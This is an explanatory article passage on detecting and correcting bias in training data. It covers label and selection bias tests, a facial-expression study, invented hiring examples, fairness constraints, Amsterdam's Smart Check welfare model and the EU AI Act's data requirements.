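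Next, the developer can train the model on random samples of increasing size and plot each group's error against its number of records. More data of the same kind will probably help if the gap in error between groups narrows as the samples grow, but probably won't if the gap has levelled off. However, this test measures error against the recorded labels, so a model that has learned a consistent prejudice may show no gap at any sample size.

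Checking the labels requires measuring at least a random sample of cases more accurately, for example with a biopsy instead of a doctor's judgement by eye. The sample has to include people with negative labels. If recruiters rejected 30% of the qualified women, an audit of only the women they accepted would find none of these mistakes. A random sample that included 100 qualified women would estimate the 30% rejection rate with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. A few hundred careful labels can therefore reveal a bias that would not show up in a much larger number of ordinary records.

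Retraining a model while varying only the suspected skew shows whether that skew changes the model, as in the X-ray experiments with different shares of men and women, and in some of the experiments on faces. Several runs are needed for each version of the data because results can vary slightly between runs.

The last test is for a feedback loop. An organisation can log each of its model's scores, the decision that followed, and the source of every new training record. A police force, for instance, would record whether a resident reported a crime or officers found it on a patrol that the software had suggested. Making some decisions at random also helps. Suppose groups A and B submit equal numbers of applications to a benefits office, which checks 1,000 selected by its model and another 1,000 selected at random. If the checks on the model's selections find three times as many mistakes in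 group B as in group A, but the random checks find equal numbers, the difference comes from how the model selected applications.

### An example from facial expressions

In *Assessing Demographic Bias Transfer from Dataset to Model*, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2022) applied three of these tests to software that classifies facial expressions. They used AffectNet, a collection of about 290,000 labelled images from web searches, and had other software estimate each person's gender and race. About 64% of the training images showed White people. Men appeared in almost exactly half of the images, but in 72% of those labelled "angry".

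Their measure of unequal performance starts from recall, the share of faces with a given expression that the model classifies correctly. If $R(y,s)$ is the recall for expression $y$ in group $s$, and there are $n$ groups, the disparity for that expression is

$$\text{ID}(y) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{s} \left(1 - \frac{R(y,s)}{\max_{s'} R(y,s')}\right)$$

For example, if a model recognises anger in 60% of angry men and 45% of angry women, the disparity is 1 − 45/60, or 0.25. The researchers averaged this over eight expressions and trained each version of the model ten times. These are some of the results:

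| Training set | Images | Accuracy | Race disparity | Gender disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix, 1% | 2,839 | 33.5% | 0.422 | 0.264 |
| Original mix, 13% | 36,907 | 48.4% | 0.284 | 0.144 |
| Original mix, 36% | 102,204 | 51.1% | 0.289 | 0.157 |
| Original mix, all | 283,901 | 55.8% | 0.268 | 0.133 |
| Balanced by race | 32,452 | 45.7% | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| Balanced by gender | 117,790 | 51.8% | 0.273 | 0.091 |
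| Men only | 117,790 | 50.7% | 0.277 | 0.185 |
| Women only | 117,790 | 50.2% | 0.315 | 0.242 |

Increasing the number of images from 2,839 to 36,907 reduced the race disparity by about a third. A further increase, to nearly eight times as many images, reduced it only slightly more, so adding images in the same mix would probably not remove it.

Simply counting people would have wrongly identified race as the problem, because White people outnumbered everyone else, and missed gender, because the totals were equal. Balancing the data by race didn't reduce the race disparity compared with a similarly sized sample that kept the original mix. Including equal numbers of men and women for every expression broke the link between men and anger, and reduced the gender disparity from 0.157 to 0.091. A second dataset, FER+, gave similar results, although balancing it by race roughly doubled the measured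 association between gender and expression.

Dominguez-Catena and colleagues suggest that the race disparity may come from something other than the mix, such as differences in image quality. Chance may also contribute, because the test set had only 4,000 images, or about 500 per expression, divided among seven racial groups. The measure compares every group with the best one, so random variation pushes it above zero even for a fair model.

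Balancing a dataset by deleting images can also make the model less accurate. The race-balanced set kept only about 11% of the original images, and the model trained on it was 10 percentage points less accurate than the model trained on all of them and showed no less disparity. Balancing by gender lowered accuracy by 4 points and reduced the gender disparity by about a third.

### Two invented hiring tables

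Sometimes nobody has a better measure of the truth, and the developer has only the biased records. The pattern of the gap can then still give a clue. Favier and colleagues illustrate this with invented hiring records. In the first dataset below, which appeared earlier in the discussion of wrong labels, women are two thirds as likely as men with the same degree to have a positive label. The second has a different pattern:

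| Degree | First dataset, men | First dataset, women | Second dataset, men | Second dataset, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) | 30 of 70 (43%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |

In the second dataset, the ratio of women's rate of positive labels to men's is 0.78 for master's degrees and 0.80 for doctorates, but the ratio of their odds is two thirds for both. Among people with master's degrees, the odds of a positive label are 30 to 40 (0.75) for men and 10 to 20 (0.5) for women. Among people with doctorates, they are 1 for men and 0.67 for women.

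The diagnosis assumes that men and women with the same degree are equally likely to be truly suitable, and that the distortion depends only on a person's sex and true suitability. Under these assumptions, label bias makes women's rates a straight-line function of men's, which fits only the first dataset. Selection bias makes women's odds a constant multiple of men's, which fits only the second.

The two datasets also need different corrections. If the men's records are sound, the developer should multiply women's rates by 1.5 in the first dataset and their odds by 1.5 in the second. Using the first correction on the second dataset would raise the estimate for women with doctorates from 40% to 60%, instead of the correct 50%.

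The second dataset also doesn't show which group's records are skewed. The company could have lost the files of some suitable women, or it could have kept too many files of suitable men. Both would produce the same odds ratio, but they imply different true rates.

Real data would rarely give such a clear answer. If the second dataset came from label bias, and people with bachelor's degrees really had no chance of a positive label, the rate for women with doctorates should be 38.9%, not 40%. The company would need about 29,000 people in each of the four groups with higher degrees for that difference to reach two standard errors. The odds in the first dataset are much further from a constant ratio, so a smaller sample could settle that case.

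Changing the assumption about who is truly suitable can also reverse the diagnosis, and the records can't be used to check which assumption is right. In a third dataset from the same paper, the rates of positive labels for bachelor's, master's and doctorate holders are 33%, 67% and 67% for men, and 33%, 33% and 67% for women. No straight line or constant ratio of odds relates the men's rates to the women's, so neither kind of bias can explain them if equal degrees mean equal suitability. If the sexes are equal only overall, with half of each suitable, label bias could produce these rates. This could happen, for example, if recruiters had accepted 78% of suitable men and 67% of suitable women, along with 33% of unsuitable men and 22% of unsuitable women.

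If a trained model uses sex as an input, a developer can try a similar test by switching each applicant's recorded sex and comparing the two scores. Label bias is a plausible explanation if the paired scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against each other, and selection bias is a plausible explanation if the corresponding odds do. Favier and colleagues caution that their conditions are theoretical and that the distortion may also depend on other features.

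### Matching the repair to the cause

The tests point to different repairs:

| What the tests find | Likely cause | Repair | What will not fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap narrows as the samples grow | Too few records from a group | Collect more data, especially on that group | New labels for the old records |
| The gap stays flat with more data but narrows when the group's share rises | The group counts too little in the average | Reweighting or worst-group training | More data in the same proportions |
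| Outcomes in the file differ from those in a random sample | Entry depends on the outcome | A random sample, or weights based on each record's chance of entry | More data from the same source |
| Labels disagree with a better measure, more often for one group | Label bias | A better label, or a correction based on the audit | Equal numbers from each group |
| The labels are accurate, but the model uses group membership as a clue | An accurate record of an unequal world | Equal numbers from each group for every label | More accurate labels |
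| Random checks disagree with the records that the model's choices produced | A feedback loop | Random exploration and correction for exposure | Retraining on all the new records |

Reweighting works best when the developer knows how likely each record was to enter the data. The benefits file includes 40% of group B's fraudulent claims and 10% of its honest ones, so each fraudulent record should get a weight of 2.5 and each honest record a weight of 10. The 20 fraudulent records then count as 50 and the 95 honest ones as 950, which restores the true fraud rate of 5%.

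Developers rarely know these chances. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed a method called reweighing that doesn't require them. It gives every record with group $a$ and label $y$ the weight

$$w(a,y) = \frac{P(a)\,P(y)}{P(a,y)}$$

where all the probabilities come from the dataset. The method makes the label independent of the group. The benefits file has about 6 fraudulent claims from group A and 20 from B, and the same total number of claims from each. Reweighing makes both count as 13, so each group gets a fraud rate of about 11%. The groups are now equal, as they are in truth, but both rates are more than twice as high as they should be. And if one group really did commit more fraud, the method would erase a true difference.

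Worst-group training minimises the error of the group with the highest error, instead of the average error. In the earlier example with a single cut-off for two groups, where group A supplies 90% of the data, it would raise the pooled error from 2% to 10%. Most of the errors would fall on group A, which previously had none. Wrong labels can distort the results, as they can with Hashimoto and colleagues' similar method.

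Random exploration has a more direct downside. Suppose a bank lends to a random 5% of the applicants its model would refuse. Each of these loans stands for 20 such applicants and should get a weight of 20 in training, the same kind of correction as for the police patrols. The bank learns whether its model was wrong about these people, but it will have to accept more defaults. In policing or benefit fraud investigations, exploration means checking people whom nobody suspects, though it spreads the burden evenly.

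### What a fairness constraint can repair

A developer can also add a penalty to the loss when the model favours one group, instead of changing the data. Many researchers have reported that such penalties reduce accuracy, but they usually measured it on data with the same bias as the training set, where disagreeing with a wrong label counts as an error.

For *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Tristan and colleagues created a fair artificial dataset, added increasing amounts of label bias or selection bias, and tested their models on both the biased and the original versions. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds. With label bias, penalizing the model for violating demographic parity made it fairer and also raised its F1 score on the original data, so there was no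 trade-off between fairness and accuracy in this case.

By contrast, Wick and colleagues judged that every fairness method but one "succumb[ed] to selection bias," according to Favier and colleagues, who explain these results mathematically. The exception measured parity on a separate, unbiased set of people without labels, so a developer who can draw a random sample of applicants could use this method without knowing who is suitable.

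An invented example shows why the penalty goes wrong when the data has selection bias. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, half of them with a degree. In both groups, 80% of people with a degree and 20% of those without one are suitable, so half of each group is suitable. The company's file contains everyone in A, but only half of the suitable people in B and all of the unsuitable ones. That leaves 75 people from B, 30 with a degree and 45 without.

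A perfectly fair model gives every applicant with a degree a score of 80% and everyone else 20%. In the file, its average score is 50% for A, but for B it is

$$\frac{30 \times 80\% + 45 \times 20\%}{75} = 44\%$$

The correct model therefore fails demographic parity on the biased data by 6 percentage points. If the developer closes the gap by adding 6 points to every score in B, the average among all applicants will be 56% for B and 50% for A. Favier and colleagues prove that such a gap appears whenever selection works against only one group, even with unlimited data, unless the features reveal nothing about the outcome. Label bias doesn't cause this problem because it leaves the mix of people unchanged. The file would still contain 50 people from B with a degree, and the correct model would average 50% for both groups.

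Even when the labels are biased, the constraint helps only if the groups' true rates of the outcome are equal, as they were in Wick and colleagues' data. It also has to change the scores of the right people. A hospital could enrol equal shares of Black and White patients and still choose the wrong patients in both groups.

Accuracy on biased data can be misleading. As Wick and colleagues added label bias, the ordinary model's performance on the biased test set fell and then rose. Favier and colleagues explain that when the bias is extreme, group membership alone predicts the label well, so the most discriminatory model looks accurate.

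The method that theory recommends can still fail. In experiments on artificial data, Favier and colleagues expected reweighing to correct selection bias, but it performed poorly. They were not sure why, but suspected that the type of model they used, a random forest, responds weakly to weights. A developer still has to test the repaired model on data that does not share the original bias.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

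Amsterdam tried this kind of repair on Smart Check, a model it began to design in 2019 to screen welfare applications and flag those that needed an investigation. Caseworkers had previously done this screening. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants or visit their homes. More than half of the investigations found no wrongdoing, and the city wanted to carry out fewer of them and find mistakes in a larger share.

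Amsterdam shared its code and let journalists design tests for the city to run on the confidential data. The main accounts are Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, which describes the analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which tells the story of the project.

Smart Check used 15 features, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. This risked selection bias, because more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in ordinary practice. It also risked label bias, because the label was open to subjective interpretation, as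 the city admitted.

Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Dutch applicants fare better on the first three measures, and non-Dutch applicants fare better on the last. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch cases and 60% of the non-Dutch cases in this data were labelled "investigation worthy". Because these rates differ, an imperfect model cannot satisfy every measure at once. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. This measure is also practical, because an office can calculate it without investigating the people the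 model did not flag.

The city first tried the model on real applications from 2021 and 2022, without consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

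To correct the model, the team reweighted the training data. Among cases labelled "investigation worthy", it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the remaining cases, it did the reverse. Like reweighing, this removes part of the link between nationality and the label. It makes sense if officials had investigated too many non-Western people who had made mistakes, or too few who had not. After the change, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of Western and non-Western applicants.

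The team had corrected only for nationality, so men were still more likely than women to be wrongly flagged. The gap between parents and other applicants grew. A better model can still narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it calls such trade-offs unavoidable.

The Participation Council, an advisory body that includes welfare recipients, had opposed the project from the start. Its objections led the city to drop age and some other features, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that screening everyone with an algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women.

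The city went ahead with a live pilot on nearly 1,600 applications, which ran from June to August 2023 according to Lighthouse Reports. This time the bias was reversed. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers had and was hardly better at finding cases that needed an investigation.

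The model raised too many flags because half of the cases in its training file were positive, so it overestimated how common such cases are. Reweighting by nationality doesn't correct that. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could have raised the threshold for flagging.

The reversal is harder to explain. The weights may have overcorrected, but they targeted nationality, and the gap between men and women reversed too. The applicants may have changed since 2022, or the small sample may have played a part. If 10% of 800 men and 12.2% of 800 women were wrongly flagged, the difference would be only 1.4 standard errors. The two accounts also differ on the caseworkers' role. Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the model's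 results with theirs.

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot. Members of the team wanted about another year to improve the model, but they could not say for certain that it did not discriminate. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

Amsterdam then went back to having caseworkers screen applicants, although their screening had shown a bias against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but postponed it several times. Stopping the model protected applicants from its mistakes but did not make the existing system fairer. The pilot still worked as a test, because the repaired model had looked fair until the city tried it on new applicants.

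### What European law requires of training data

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act will make some of these tests a legal duty for "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many tools for hiring, credit, policing and public benefits. The current text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires the data for training and testing such systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and people the system is intended for.

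Developers will have to document where the data came from, how they labelled it, and what they assume it measures. They must look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate steps to prevent and reduce them. The article doesn't specify a fairness measure or a maximum gap between groups.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August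 2030.

The article covers selection bias most clearly, by requiring representative data. Its rules on errors, labelling and assumptions also cover label bias. For example, a company that used medical costs to measure illness would have to state that assumption. An accurate record of past inequality is a harder case because the data may be representative and free of errors, but the duty to look for discriminatory bias can still apply. Recital 67, an explanatory passage reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions historical data as a source of bias.

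The EU AI Act also covers feedback loops, requiring developers to pay particular attention to bias "where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". Under Article 15, developers of systems that keep learning after release must eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible. Neither passage mentions skew from users, such as a small and unrepresentative set of raters, but the general duty to examine bias could cover it.

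Amsterdam had already done much of what Article 10 lists. It had examined the data for bias, chosen a fairness measure and tried to correct the model, and its pilot still went wrong. A regulator might have asked whether 3,400 past investigations represented all applicants, a weakness the reweighting did not address.

Most of these tests require knowing who belongs to which group, and European law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity. The 2026 amendments moved an existing exception into a new Article 4a and widened it. Developers of high-risk systems may use sensitive data to find and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must protect the data and delete it afterwards. The European Parliament and Council also extended this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems and to developers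 and users of other AI, but did not require them to run such checks.

### Test images made with consent

Another way to learn people's group membership is to ask them. Sony AI did this for the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which it released in November 2025. AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025), a conversation with the project's leader, describes it as the first public, globally diverse set of human images collected with consent for testing bias across many vision tasks. The set contains more than 10,000 images. According to Scimex's *New photo dataset aims to help spot AI biases responsibly*, they show almost 2,000 people from 81 countries or regions, who were told about the project and its risks before agreeing to take part.

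Participants in the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) described themselves, so a developer doesn't have to use software to guess their gender or ancestry, as researchers did for AffectNet. The *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) also lists cameras, lighting and distance among the conditions that the benchmark can test. Testing them could help distinguish a model that fails on dark skin from one that fails in poor light.

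Such data takes much more effort to collect than images from the web. Sony AI's *The FHIBE Team* (2025) says that the dataset took three years to make and that its design included paying participants. Nature Asia reports that the dataset's makers compared it with 27 existing datasets and found it more diverse and stronger on consent, but acknowledged that it was difficult and expensive to create.

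FHIBE is a benchmark for testing models, so it can expose a gap but doesn't supply the large amount of training data that might be needed to close it. The people who agree to take part may also differ from those who don't. And the dataset is small for some purposes, with an average of about 25 people per country or region. For face matching, a group of 100 people provides only 4,950 pairs of strangers. If a system falsely matched one pair in 100,000, a test on that group would most likely produce no false matches, even though the same error rate could produce many in a police search of millions of photographs.
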